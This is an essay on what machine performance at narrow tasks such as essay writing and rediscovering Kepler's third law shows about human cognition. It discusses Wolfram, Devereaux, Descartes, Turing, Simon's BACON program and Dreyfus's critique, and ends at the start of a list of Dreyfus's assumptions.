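# What Machine Performance on Narrow Tasks Shows About Human Minds

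## The question and the four conclusions people draw from a machine's success

Computer programs now match or beat people at many tasks that once seemed to require intelligence, such as playing chess, writing essays and proving theorems. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have argued since the 1950s about what these successes show about people. Some conclude that the human ability was computationally simple. Others reply that only the task was simple, that people do it differently, or that the machine has not really done it.

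In late 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that could write a passable essay on request. It runs on a large language model, a program that learns from a vast body of text how texts tend to continue. Within three months, two writers had drawn opposite lessons from its essays. The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram (2023) argued that ChatGPT succeeded because writing an essay is a "computationally shallower" problem than people had thought, not because computers had suddenly become much more powerful. He took this as a step towards a theory of how people write. The historian Bret Devereaux (2023), in *Collections*, denied that ChatGPT had written an essay at all. He described an essay as a box in which one person delivers thoughts to another. The writer observes a subject, reaches a conclusion about it, organises the evidence and only then puts it into words. In his view,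 ChatGPT did only the last step, so its boxes were empty.

Devereaux tested ChatGPT by asking how two books on Roman strategy were related. The later book is an open rebuttal of the earlier one, but ChatGPT described each and said that they "intersect in some ways". He limited his verdict to the ChatGPT of that month, which was wise, because language models can now do much of what he said it could not. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes how today's models browse the web and retrieve sources.

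In a study published in 2024, researchers at the University of Reading invented 33 psychology students and submitted ChatGPT's answers to real exams in their names. The BBC's *AI can beat university students, study suggests* reports that markers raised no concerns about 94% of the answers, and that the answers scored on average half a grade boundary higher than those of real students. The exception was the 1,500-word essay, on which ChatGPT did no better than the students, according to Times Higher Education's *AI exam answers undetected and outperform students at UK campus*. Goldbach (2026), in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*, cites research by England's university regulator and the body Advance HE reporting that AI tools can complete many unsupervised assessments to a high standard, sometimes in minutes. That research collected the views of 244 staff and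 91 students rather than counting marked scripts. Better essays would not settle the disagreement between Wolfram and Devereaux, which is mainly over what an essay is evidence of.

### Tasks, capacities and processes

A task is a defined piece of work with a standard of success, such as winning at chess, proving a stated theorem, or earning a pass mark for 1,500 words on a set question. A capacity is the human ability that people think the task draws on, such as judgement or understanding. A process is the series of steps from the task's input to its output. Wolfram reasons from the task to the process. Devereaux insists that something can perform the task (producing text of the right form) without having the capacity (having thoughts about Rome).

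Cognitive scientists use a related distinction, which the linguist Noam Chomsky drew in 1965, between performance and competence. Performance is what someone does on a particular occasion, under its constraints, and competence is the capacity behind it. As van Duijn and colleagues point out, a single test result, whether a pass or a fail, does not settle whether the capacity is there. A child may fail a test of whether she understands that other people can hold false beliefs because she misreads the question. A language model may pass the same test because the questions and answers were in its training text, or fail it because of the prompt's format.

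For example, in *A small experiment in academic writing*, the historian Lucas Poy (2026) gave one of the cheapest models available a one-sentence request for an academic text on the historiography of Argentine labour. The result was bland, superficial and easy to recognise as machine-made. Poy then presented a second text, also drafted entirely by AI, as harder to recognise. A reader who saw only the first text would learn little about what AI can do in the subject.

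Success is narrow when it is confined to one kind of task and general when it carries over to new kinds. The success of a program that can only play chess is narrow. Current language models handle many kinds of tasks, but an exam grade or a solved problem is still a result on one task, and inferring a general ability from many such results requires further argument.

### Three claims called reductionism

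People use the word "reductionism" for at least three claims about human abilities, and evidence for one easily passes for evidence for another.

One conclusion, about what minds consist of, is that thinking is computation, whether brain cells or circuits carry it out. Wolfram (2023) holds a strong version of this view in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?*. According to his Principle of Computational Equivalence, all systems whose behaviour is not obviously simple can do equivalent kinds of computation, so a brain has no special computational ability that electronics and many natural systems lack.

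A different claim is about quantity: little computation is enough. "Little" may refer to the length of the program, the number of steps, the memory or the amount of learning data, and a procedure can be small in one respect and huge in another. By "shallow" Wolfram means few steps. In the original ChatGPT, numbers standing for the text so far passed once through the layers of a network, without loops, to yield the next word or piece of a word. But that network had 175 billion adjustable weights and had learned from billions of web pages. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, made a bolder guess about memory. He would have been surprised if a machine needed more than $10^9$ binary digits to pass for a person in typed conversation, which is half of what he reckoned the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to hold. Even at a single binary digit per weight, ChatGPT's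 network was 175 times larger. (This does not refute Turing, since some smaller program might do as well.)

Another conclusion is that an ability is "nothing but" its mechanism, so once we know the mechanism, words like "judgement" or "understanding" name nothing further. In *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls this move "justaism", from the phrase "just a". Devereaux applies it to a machine when he calls ChatGPT a very sophisticated version of the software that guesses your next word on a phone, and reductionists about human capacities apply it to people.

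Someone can accept that minds consist of computation and still reject the claims that a little computation is enough and that nobody ever judges anything. The brain may be a computer that needs an enormous memory and twenty years of learning. People could still judge things if their brains were computers, just as a proof made of ink marks can still prove something. On this view, judging well means running a certain computation, and people who run it really do judge. Wolfram himself found very short programs whose outcome nobody can learn except by working through every step, so we can know that something is a computation without knowing how much work it takes.

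### The four conclusions

When a program succeeds at a task, people draw conclusions of increasing strength from it:

1. This procedure can do the task.
2. People do the task by a similar procedure.
3. The human capacity is no more than that procedure.
4. Humans are therefore not special.

Conclusion 1 is closest to the evidence, but it still depends on the premise that the standard of success measures the task and not something easier. Devereaux attacks this premise, arguing that a reader who rewards the form of an essay has not checked whether it contains a thought. The English research that Goldbach reports raises a similar worry about human students, who can now complete many assessments without showing the knowledge those assessments are meant to measure.

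Conclusion 2 requires either the premise that there is only one practical way to do the task or separate evidence about how people do it. That premise is often false. *Relax. Machines Already Took Our Jobs*, from the Computer History Museum, notes that some "high" intellectual functions, including serious parts of logic and mathematics, proved far easier to simulate than most people had imagined. It also quotes the AI pioneer John McCarthy as saying that aeroplanes fly well without flapping their wings. One can accept both points, and therefore conclusion 1, without accepting conclusion 2.

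A machine's outputs are a poor guide to how it produces them. Turing wrote a program that used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one. To assess claims about a machine's cognition, van Duijn and colleagues therefore look beyond behaviour, which is all an exam tests, to what information the system's internal states encode and whether the system uses it.

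Conclusion 3 also requires the assumption that the capacity contains nothing beyond what the task calls on, as well as the "nothing but" claim. Someone who writes a good essay on the Roman frontier can usually also defend it, notice when a new book undermines it and change their mind. If these abilities are part of understanding the subject, a procedure for producing the essay may be only part of the capacity. Examiners have long acted on this idea. Turing mentions the oral examination, used to find out whether a candidate understands something or has learned it "parrot fashion", and Goldbach wants universities to assess how students develop and defend their work.

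Conclusion 4 requires a different sort of premise, about worth or kind. The premise is that this capacity made humans special, and could do so only while nothing else had it. Wolfram accepts much of this conclusion. He compares the belief in a unique human intellect to the old belief that we live at the centre of the universe, and says AI keeps providing evidence against it. But he still thinks our particular history and accumulated knowledge make us what he calls "specifically special". Conclusion 4 can seem to follow at once, perhaps because there is also a more direct way to reach it. A person who thinks humans are special because nothing else can write an essay loses that reason as soon as conclusion 1 is true, whatever goes on in human writers.

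### Descartes's two tests

The argument is older than computers. In *A Discourse on Method* (1637), Descartes imagined machines that looked like us and copied our actions as closely as was practical, and he offered two tests for telling them from people. The first was speech. He argued that a machine might utter words, and even cry out that it was hurt when touched in a certain place, but could never reply appropriately to whatever was said to it, as even the dullest person can.

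The second test concerns action. A machine might do many things as well as we do or better, but it would fail at others, and those failures would show that it did not act from knowledge. Descartes wrote that reason is a "universal instrument", available on every occasion, whereas a machine's organs need a particular arrangement for each action. He concluded that no machine could in practice contain enough arrangements for all the occurrences of life.

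Descartes applied the same reasoning to animals, some of which outdo us in certain actions. He argued that if this proved they had minds, they would have more reason than any of us and would surpass us in everything. He compared them to a clock, which is made of wheels and weights but keeps time better than we can. Descartes would therefore accept only conclusion 1 about the clock, and he treats excellence at one thing combined with helplessness at others as evidence against a mind.

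All this depends on the engineering premise that each action needs its own arrangement of parts. Turing's account of the digital computer greatly weakened that premise. With enough memory and speed, and the right program, one such computer can imitate any machine that moves between distinct, definite states. Descartes could have answered that the special arrangement had only moved from the organs into the program, since Turing's computer needed a new program for every job. That answer is harder to give about a language model, because one trained network replies to questions on almost any subject. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (Pizzochero and Dellaferrera, 2025) observes that such models appear to do what Descartes thought inconceivable in his speech test. His action test is wider. The paper cites the philosopher Gerald Erion, who reads it as a test of common sense, of doing what even the most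 simple-minded adult can do, and typed conversation covers only part of that.

### Turing's game and the skin of an onion

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* cites archival evidence that Turing knew of Descartes's language test when he wrote his 1950 paper. Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too meaningless to discuss, so he replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's part, and the question becomes whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. In the version that became standard, the interrogator has to tell a machine from a person. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine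 correctly after five minutes. Programs at the end of the century fell far short of this. Van Duijn and colleagues note that current language models pass.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that if a machine consistently passed the Turing test against an interrogator who knew that one of the parties was a machine, this would be some reason to credit it with intelligence. The philosopher Ned Block objected that it is logically possible for something with no intelligence to pass every test of this kind. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, add that Descartes and Turing both treated conversation as evidence of thought, and that language models have broken the link between conversation and thought in practice.

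The game was never meant to reveal how people think. Turing noted that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He replied that nobody need worry about this if the machine plays well. That reply is fair when the question is about the machine, but it doesn't support conclusion 2.

Later in the paper, Turing compares the human mind to an onion. We can explain some operations of the mind or brain in purely mechanical terms, and we say that these are not the real mind, only a skin to strip off. Underneath we find another such operation and strip that off too. If we keep going, we either reach the real mind or come to a skin with nothing inside, in which case the whole mind is mechanical. Turing does not assert that the centre is empty, and he describes the passage as a recitation "tending to produce belief" rather than a convincing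 argument. He also notes that a wholly mechanical mind would still not be a digital machine, because the nervous system varies continuously.

If the passage is read as an argument that the centre is empty, it assumes that every layer will eventually be peeled away. Past explanations give this some support, but they cannot guarantee that we will explain the last layer. The argument also assumes that we can explain one operation at a time and leave the rest for later. This is doubtful if, as the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus held, human skill does not consist of rules.

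The rule for stripping is odder. It is unclear why an operation should stop belonging to the real mind once someone has explained it. The same habit appears in the "AI effect", the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. Without the stripping rule, an empty centre is no loss, because the layers are the mind. The onion would then support the claim that minds are mechanical, but would have no bearing on the claims that little computation is enough and that judgement is nothing but a mechanism.

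Each skin must also explain something that people do. A program that writes essays by its own method establishes conclusion 1 but removes no skin from the human mind. It begins to remove one only when someone has shown that human writers use a similar method, which is conclusion 2.

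## The case that human abilities are simpler than they seem: Simon and the rediscovery of Kepler's law

To remove a skin from Turing's onion, someone has to show that people get their results by the same kind of steps as a machine. Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, spent much of his career trying to do this. He began writing programs with the computer scientist Allen Newell in the 1950s. He came to believe that the human mind is a fairly simple device whose behaviour looks complicated because the world is complicated.

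### The ant on the beach

In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Simon (1996) introduces the idea with an ant walking home across a beach. Its path is irregular and hard to describe, but the complexity comes from the beach. The ant has only a general sense of where home lies and deals with each pebble and dune as it reaches it. Another small creature with the same home might follow much the same path, and so might a robot with a few rules, such as climbing steep slopes at an angle. Simon proposes that an ant, "viewed as a behaving system, is quite simple", and then proposes the same of human beings.

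He meant this as an empirical hypothesis. It implies that we can account for most of what a creature does from its goals and surroundings, plus a few facts about its inner workings. Ants and people are plainly complex at the level of cells, and the hypothesis does not deny this. Simon's claim is much broader than Wolfram's claim about essays, because it covers all human thinking.

Simon hedged his hypothesis in two ways. He limited the discussion to thinking and left out "glands and viscera", although he believed that the hypothesis held for the whole person. He also counted a person's memory as part of the environment rather than the person. The second hedge is a large concession, because an expert's knowledge is vast and takes years to acquire, yet on Simon's accounting none of it makes the expert any less simple. His hypothesis is mainly that the program is short, not that people need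 little memory or learning.

His evidence came largely from puzzles. In one, the solver must replace each letter in DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT with a different digit so that the sum is correct, given that D is 5. There are 362,880 ways to assign the remaining digits, far too many for a person to try. A good solver looks for columns that narrow down a letter's value. In the last column, 5 + 5 makes T zero and carries 1. The next column to the left is L + L + 1, so R is odd. In another column, O plus E gives O, which is possible only if E is 0 or 9, and T is already 0, so E is 9. A few more steps like these give the solution, 526485 + 197485 = 723970.

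Once the solver has chosen this strategy, the puzzle determines the route, much as the beach determines the ant's. The solver's own nature shows mainly in mistakes, such as forgetting which digits have been assigned or which assumptions were provisional. Simon thought the same few limits appeared in every task he examined. A person can briefly hold about seven familiar items in mind, or two after an interruption, and needs roughly eight seconds to store a new one in long-term memory. He regarded everything else in problem solving as technique that people learn and can improve.

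Simon conceded that he did not fully know how people learned or discovered the strategies they used on the puzzle. He knew only that people with a stronger background in mathematics used more sophisticated ones.

### Matching a program to a person's words

A program that solves DONALD + GERALD shows that its method works, which is conclusion 1. Newell and Simon developed a method to test conclusion 2, that people do it in a similar way. They asked a person to think aloud while working on a problem and recorded what the person said. From the transcript, called a protocol, they worked out what the solver knew at each moment and did next. They then wrote a program to go through the same sequence and compared its trace, the printed record of its steps, with the protocol. Someone who remarks early on that R must be odd is not trying 362,880 possibilities in order, so a program that does so is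 a bad theory of that person even if it gets the answer.

Gigerenzer and Goldstein explain in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer* that American psychologists of the time typically ran controlled experiments on large groups of students, while Newell and Simon might study a single chess expert. Asking people to think aloud was an older German practice, which the psychologist Karl Duncker had used. Newell and Simon submitted a paper to a logic journal with one of their programs, the Logic Theorist, as a co-author, but the journal rejected it.

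Simon took the comparison between mind and computer literally. He told Gigerenzer and Goldstein that programs simulating human thought were psychological theories, with the same standing as the differential equations of physics. When he announced in 1957 that there were now machines "that think, that learn, and that create", the mathematician Richard Bellman called it irresponsible to use such words of machines without carefully defining them. Newell and Simon replied that they were using the words in exactly the sense they have when applied to people.

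A close match between a program's trace and a person's spoken protocol is far better evidence about people than a correct answer. But the method may produce some of the match. Simon recalled that, because computers do one thing at a time, it was natural to suppose that people do too, and he built that assumption into EPAM, a program that simulates memorising. Gigerenzer and Goldstein treat this as an example of scientists turning their tools into theories. A protocol is a poor test of this assumption because a person can say only one thing at a time, however many things the brain is doing.

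### Why no special faculty is needed

Simon's most ambitious use of this approach was on scientific discovery, which people often credit to genius. In *Scientific Discovery as Problem Solving*, Simon, Langley and Bradshaw (1981) asked whether discovery needs its own theory or is a special case of ordinary problem solving. They granted that, unlike a laboratory puzzle, discovery often involves many scientists over long periods, and that its goal is often vague. Darwin, they suggested, was looking for nothing more definite than a way to put order into confusing data. But they argued that a large problem breaks down into smaller ones, which scientists solve the same way anyone else solves problems.

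Simon and his colleagues called these means weak methods, techniques that need little knowledge of the subject. One is to generate candidate solutions and test them. Another is to modify earlier candidates based on how they did. A third, means-ends analysis, is to compare the present state with the goal and look for a step that reduces the difference. Experts have stronger methods for familiar problems and hardly need to search, but revolutionary scientists work on unfamiliar problems and have to search and backtrack as novices do, which they found "understandable, if ironic".

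In *The Scientist as Problem Solver* (1987), Simon reasoned that if a program starts from essentially the same conditions as a historical discoverer and makes the same discovery, its processes are sufficient for making it. They are therefore a possible explanation of how the human did it. Psychologists already have evidence that people use processes of this kind to solve puzzles, choose chess moves and make medical diagnoses. If those processes also produce discoveries, then on grounds of parsimony there is no reason to assume a further faculty of creative genius.

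This does not prove that the discoverer had no such faculty, since two different mechanisms can produce the same result. But anyone who believes in the faculty now has to identify something discoverers do that ordinary problem solving cannot. The argument from parsimony applies only to the work that the program reproduces, which may be a small part of what the discoverer did.

### Intuition, insight and inspiration

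Sudden illumination is an obvious candidate for what has been left out. The mathematician Henri Poincaré reported that an important idea came to him as he stepped onto a bus, which does not sound like searching through options. *Explaining the Ineffable* (Simon, 1995) addresses intuition, insight and inspiration together, and explains intuition as recognition. When someone who has learned a great many patterns sees a familiar one, what they know about it comes to mind at once. We recognise a friend's face in the same way, quickly and without being able to say how.

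In *What is a Systematic Method of Scientific Discovery?*, another paper from 1995, Simon treats insight the same way, arguing that many "aha" moments begin with surprise. Alexander Fleming noticed that bacteria were breaking up near a mould in one of his dishes. The biochemist Hans Krebs noticed that adding a little ornithine, an amino acid, produced an unexpected amount of urea. Both knew enough to expect something else, so the odd result caught their attention. Each then worked out the extent of the effect and looked for its cause. Simon and his colleague Deepak Kulkarni wrote a program, KEKADA, that simulates Krebs's research in this way. It compares results with expectations and tries to explain any differences.

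The account explains why illumination comes mostly to people who already know a lot about the subject. It also relies mostly on memory, which Simon had counted as part of the environment. Recognition may be a simple process, but a person needs years of biochemistry to recognise what Krebs recognised.

### How BACON finds Kepler's third law

The best-known evidence for Simon's view is BACON, a series of programs that Pat Langley developed with Simon and others from the late 1970s. They named it after Francis Bacon, who wanted science to build up from observations. BACON rediscovered several laws, including Johannes Kepler's third law of planetary motion, published in 1619. Under this law, the cube of a planet's average distance from the Sun, $D$, is proportional to the square of the time it takes to orbit, $P$, so $D^3/P^2$ is the same for every planet.

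BACON looks for something that stays the same. Three of its rules are enough for this case:

- If two quantities rise together, consider their ratio.
- If one quantity rises while another falls, consider their product.
- If a quantity stays constant, or very nearly so, propose it as a law.

The table applies these rules to three planets, with distances measured in units of the Earth's distance from the Sun and periods in years.

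| Quantity | Mercury | Earth | Jupiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| $D$ | 0.387 | 1 | 5.203 |
| $P$ | 0.241 | 1 | 11.86 |
| $D/P$ | 1.606 | 1 | 0.439 |
| $D^2/P$ | 0.621 | 1 | 2.283 |
| $D^3/P^2$ | 0.998 | 1 | 1.001 |

From Mercury to Jupiter, $D$ and $P$ rise together, so the program takes their ratio. $D/P$ is not constant. It falls as $D$ rises, so the program multiplies the two and gets $D^2/P$. This isn't constant either, but it rises as $D/P$ falls, so the program multiplies those two:

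$$\frac{D}{P} \times \frac{D^2}{P} = \frac{D^3}{P^2}$$

The result varies by only about 0.3% across the three planets, and the program outputs it as a law. The rules also permit some unhelpful steps. For example, $D^2/P$ and $P$ rise together, so the program could try their ratio, $D^2/P^2$, which falls from 2.58 to 0.19. But there are few such steps, and a patient person could do the whole search on the back of an envelope.

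None of BACON's rules is specific to planets. *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* describes how a later version of the program used a few simple heuristics (rules of thumb) to rediscover several physical laws, including the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. This generality matters to Simon's argument because a program written only to find Kepler's law would do very little to support it.

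### What the program was given

Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) argue that BACON gives a distorted picture of human thought because it starts from representations that its programmers prepared by hand. Their paper is about high-level perception, the process of making sense of complex data at a conceptual level. BACON was given two columns of numbers, while Kepler had many kinds of data, which he could have interpreted in many ways. Chalmers and his coauthors accuse BACON's creators of "20-20 hindsight" and describe the program's world as one of "hand-picked, pre-structured data" (highlighted in Harkness, *Salient Sentence Summary*).

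The astronomy makes the objection stronger. Astronomers in Kepler's day could not observe a planet's distance from the Sun. They measured the directions in which planets appeared and used a model of the orbits to turn these into distances. The column headed $D$ therefore depends on a theory, and a person has to accept that planets go round the Sun before thinking of making such a column. Kepler described the third law as agreeing with his seventeen years of work on the observations of the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe. The idea came to him on 8 March 1618, but he rejected it after making a mistake in the calculation, then returned to it successfully on 15 May. BACON reproduces roughly the work of those last ten weeks, leaving out the mistake.

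The first version of the program used even easier data. Heeffer notes in *Models of Scientific Discovery* that the data came from three imaginary planets, with distances of 1, 4 and 9 and periods of 1, 8 and 27. The program's creators said openly that they had made up these numbers to fit the law exactly. The later BACON.3 used realistic figures for the six planets Kepler knew and allowed for some error.

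Heeffer found a worse problem in another of BACON's successes, the law of refraction, which describes how light bends on passing from air into water. The law involves the sines of the angles, and BACON.4 received a table of sines. For centuries the main authority on refraction was a table of angles by the ancient astronomer Ptolemy. Heeffer fitted a curve to Ptolemy's figures and found that they match a different law perfectly. For light entering water, with $i$ the angle at which the light arrives and $r$ the angle at which it continues, both in degrees, the formula works out as

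$$r = 0.825\,i - 0.0025\,i^2$$

This law is wrong, but it fits Ptolemy's table perfectly because each increase in the table is half a degree smaller than the one before. Heeffer concludes that a program looking for formulas in the historical data would have found the wrong law. Kepler, working from a medieval version of the table, noticed that its increments were suspiciously regular and concluded that the table was wrong. Part of his skill was knowing when to distrust the data, and BACON's only equivalent is a margin of error.

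Heeffer agrees with Simon that discovery is a kind of problem solving and that we should explain it that way. But he objects that this program does not explain how these discoveries happened.

### Simon's reply and the student experiment

Simon regarded fitting formulas to data as only one part of science. In *The Scientist as Problem Solver* he compared it to a recipe for rabbit stew that begins with catching the rabbit, because a scientist needs suitable data before looking for a formula. He said he had come across such data only once in his life, in figures on how often different words appear in books. He argued that scientists' other tasks, such as choosing problems, designing experiments and inventing instruments, are also heuristic search. BACON modelled one component of science, and programs such as KEKADA modelled others. Langley, Simon and their co-authors guessed that finding laws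 in data might take 1% to 10% of a scientist's time, but Heeffer thinks even 1% is too high.

This is a reasonable defence of BACON as a piece of a larger theory, but it weakens the argument from parsimony. That argument needs a known mechanism for the whole discovery, but for choosing and constructing the variables, the step that Chalmers and his colleagues care about, Simon mostly offers the expectation that more search will be enough. They reject this in advance, arguing that perception cannot be separated from the rest of thinking even in principle, so promising a separate module to supply the table cannot rescue BACON.

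Simon's side had a better answer on the narrower question of whether people find formulas the way BACON does. *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* (1990) reports an experiment in which Yulin Qin and Simon gave 14 students the data behind Kepler's third law, without saying where the numbers came from or what they measured, and recorded the students as they looked for a law. Four found Kepler's law, and a fifth came very close. The students mostly searched among possible functions, using rules of thumb similar to BACON's. Qin and Simon found no "creative" processes in the successful students beyond those that appear in ordinary problem solving.

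The experiment is good evidence about the step it tests, fitting a formula to data. It shows that bright students, not just Kepler, can find the formula, and the recordings suggest that they do it in roughly BACON's way. It also counts against the strongest claim of Chalmers and his colleagues, because someone who has never heard of the table's subject can find the formula once the table exists. At this step, at least, fitting can be separated from perceiving. But the students received the same clean columns as the program, so the experiment does not answer the main objection. Even with the hard part done for them, nine of the 14 students did not come close to the answer.

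BACON is also a poor model of how Simon reached his own best-known idea, that the mind is a computer. Gigerenzer and Goldstein argue that he came to it by learning to program a computer in the summer of 1954, not by finding a pattern in data. Simon largely agreed, and added that only people who already thought of humans as information processors could have seen the computer that way.

### Kepler as a "high-temperature LLM"

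BACON only multiplies and divides the numbers it receives, so it could not have proposed anything very strange, as Kepler often did. In *Terence Tao*, a 2026 interview with the mathematician, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that Kepler "was a high-temperature LLM".

At each step, a large language model (LLM) gives a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called the temperature, $T$, changes the odds before the pick by making each probability $p$ proportional to $p^{1/T}$. If three continuations have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1% at a temperature of 1, they have probabilities of about 70%, 22% and 7% at a temperature of 2. A high temperature therefore makes the output more varied, and more of it is nonsense.

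Patel was speaking loosely, and meant that Kepler tried out odd relationships for about twenty years until one happened to work. In the 1590s Kepler thought the five Platonic solids (the cube, the tetrahedron and so on) fitted between the spheres of the six planets. The book containing his third law also assigns musical notes to the planets, and connects the Earth's notes, mi-fa-mi, with its misery and famine. Patel argued that language models could search in the same way if they had something like Brahe's observations to check their ideas against.

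This comparison covers where unusual hypotheses come from, which BACON left out. In Simon's terms, it describes generating and testing, which he and his colleagues thought would rarely succeed if the generator tried everything. The comparison would also be hard to test on Kepler's law, because the training data of today's language models includes many descriptions of the law.

Tao agreed that Kepler must have gone through many ideas that failed, but he stressed that ideas need an equal amount of verification, "otherwise it's slop". Brahe's observations were ten times more precise than any before them, and Tao thought the extra decimal place was essential to Kepler's results. Kepler also used the observations to find that his theory of the solids was off by about 10%. Tao wants us to celebrate Brahe as well as Kepler. He believes AI has made generating ideas almost effortless, so checking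 them is now the bottleneck.

Tao also thought that Kepler had been lucky. The third law rested on only six data points, one for each known planet, which is too few to be reliable. Tao compared it with a rule that the astronomer Johann Bode championed in the following century. In units of the Earth's distance from the Sun, the rule puts Mercury at 0.4 and gets the other distances by adding 0.4 to 0.3, 0.6, 1.2 and so on, doubling each time. It fitted the known planets fairly well, with a gap at 2.8. Then William Herschel discovered Uranus at 19.2, where the rule gives 19.6, and another astronomer found Ceres, the largest asteroid, at about 2.8. But Neptune, discovered later, is at 30.1, where the rule gives 38.8. Kepler's law does hold for Neptune, whose $D^3/P^2$ is within about 0.1% of the Earth's.

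With data on only six planets, a program that looks for formulas could reasonably have proposed both Kepler's third law and Bode's law. Later evidence separated the two, as did Newton's demonstration that Kepler's law follows from the law of gravity. BACON can find Kepler's formula, but it cannot determine that the formula deserves more trust than Bode's. Kepler may not have known this either. Tao suggested that Kepler made less of the third law than of the first two because he sensed how little data he had.

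### Which conclusions the case supports

BACON shows that a very simple procedure can find a formula that fits two clean columns of numbers. This establishes conclusion 1 for that task, which is smaller than "discovering Kepler's third law". The student experiment supports conclusion 2 for the same task. Such support is unusual, because most people who draw lessons from a machine's success have no evidence about how humans do the job. Neither conclusion has much support for Kepler's own path to the law, including the years he spent getting from Brahe's observations to the orbits.

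Simon also wanted conclusion 3. He wrote that terms such as "judgment", "creativity" and even "genius" are either "wholly dispensable" or can be defined by well-understood processes. His evidence, as far as it goes, favours defining the words over dispensing with them, because if insight is recognition, then people really do have insights. He seems to have felt this too. At the start of *The Sciences of the Artificial* he quotes the motto of the Dutch physicist Simon Stevin, "Wonderful, but not incomprehensible", and insists that explaining something does not destroy its wonder.

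As for conclusion 4, the experiment with the students mainly suggests that Kepler was less exceptional among humans than his reputation implies, since four of the 14 students could take the last step to his law. Whether humans are exceptional in nature depends on what is supposed to make them special, and Simon's programs provide no evidence about that.

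## Dreyfus's case that human skill does not consist of rules

Simon drew most of his evidence from puzzles with fixed rules and a clear goal. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, thought such puzzles were a poor guide to the rest of human thought. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, Dreyfus (1965) examined Newell and Simon's published transcripts of people thinking aloud and found steps that no program of the time took.

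Dreyfus concluded that people do much of their thinking without following rules, even unconsciously, and that digital computers, which can only follow rules, would therefore not get much further. If his claim about people is true, conclusion 2 is false for most human abilities. That claim could be true even if he was wrong about machines, because a machine might get the same results by following rules that no person uses.

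### What people did and the programs did not

In one transcript, a chess player remarked that an enemy rook was undefended and then worked out what would happen if he pushed a pawn. Dreyfus called the second step "counting out" and agreed that computers could do it. He was more interested in how the player had noticed the rook, which he attributed to "fringe consciousness", by which we take account of things at the edge of our attention without considering them one by one. The front of a familiar house looks thicker than a mere façade because we are dimly aware of the rest of the house. In the same way, cues from all over the board make one part of it look promising, and the player "zeroes in" on it.

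Someone on Simon's side could answer that the player had searched the board unconsciously. Dreyfus asked why, in that case, the player did not go on searching unconsciously until he found the best move. And if his unconscious search was too poor for that, what would he gain by doing the same thing consciously and slowly? This is a good argument against unconscious counting out, but it works only if the two stages use the same process. A quick, rough process could pick out candidates for a slow, careful one. Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked on artificial intelligence at MIT, pointed out in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968) that chess programs already had a comparable "plausible move generator" that chose which moves to analyse. Simon's later account of intuition as recognition also explains how a player could notice the rook without a search.

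The second human ability was telling the essential from the inessential. The General Problem Solver, a program by Newell, Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw, worked on logic exercises by reducing the difference between two expressions. A person doing one of these exercises realised that he should have applied a rule to only one side of an expression and went back to correct the mistake. Newell and Simon acknowledged that nothing in their program corresponded to this. Dreyfus thought the person had seen what the rule was for.

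Newell, Shaw and Simon also described a program that planned its solutions. They had first sorted its twelve logical operations into eight essential ones, such as changing "P or P" to "P", and four inessential ones, such as changing "P or Q" to "Q or P". Dreyfus objected that the programmers had done the part that took insight before the program began. Twenty-seven years later, Chalmers and his colleagues made much the same complaint about the tidy columns of data given to BACON.

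Dreyfus called the third ability tolerance of ambiguity. "Stand near me" can mean "press up against me" when someone says it to a child in a crowd, and "stand a mile away" when one scientist says it to another at Los Alamos, where the atomic bomb was developed. The listener uses the situation to make the phrase only as precise as the purpose requires.

The closest match between a program and people came from EPAM, which learned to associate pairs of nonsense syllables. Dreyfus objected that a person who learns to expect JIR after DAX could just as well be learning to expect a green light after a red one. Psychologists had chosen meaningless syllables to keep understanding out of the experiment. The program therefore matched people in a process that "does not involve comprehension", and the match was no evidence about how anyone learns a language. This seems right, and it also limits what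 we can conclude from Simon's student experiment, because the students' steps resembled BACON's on a task from which the experimenters had removed all mention of planets.

### Four classes of intelligent activity

Dreyfus used these abilities to sort intelligent activities into four classes and to predict how far computers would get with each.

| Class | Examples | Prospects for a digital computer |
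|---|---|---|
| Associationistic: meaning and context do not matter | Learning nonsense syllables, word-by-word translation | Good |
| Non-formal: meaning and context matter, and nobody has made them explicit | Riddles, everyday language, recognising distorted patterns | None |
| Simple-formal: the rules are explicit and calculation is enough | Noughts and crosses, draughts | Good |
| Complex-formal: the rules are explicit but there are too many possibilities to work through | Chess, go | Small |

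Dreyfus allowed that the line between the simple-formal and complex-formal classes was not absolute, but he argued that exponential growth in the number of possibilities turns a difference of degree into a difference in kind in practice. He thought a draughts program could explore every possibility up to twenty moves ahead, whereas a chess program had to be selective and so needed the human abilities.

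Papert checked the arithmetic behind Dreyfus's contrast between draughts and chess. A draughts position offers about 7 legal moves on average and a chess position about 30, so looking $n$ moves ahead means examining $7^n$ or $30^n$ sequences. Even with only 5 moves per position, looking 20 moves ahead means examining $5^{20}$, or about 95 trillion, sequences. At a million sequences a second, a computer would need three years to choose one move, or about 2,500 years with 7 moves per position. Papert accepted that Dreyfus may have meant only rare, forced sequences, but chess has those too. Draughts programs already played well without examining every sequence, so the need to be selective does not make chess fundamentally different from draughts.

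### Why the planets do not solve equations

Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, asked why researchers remained so confident after many disappointments. He attributed their confidence to four assumptions:

- Biological: at some level the brain works by discrete operations, like a computer's on/off switches.
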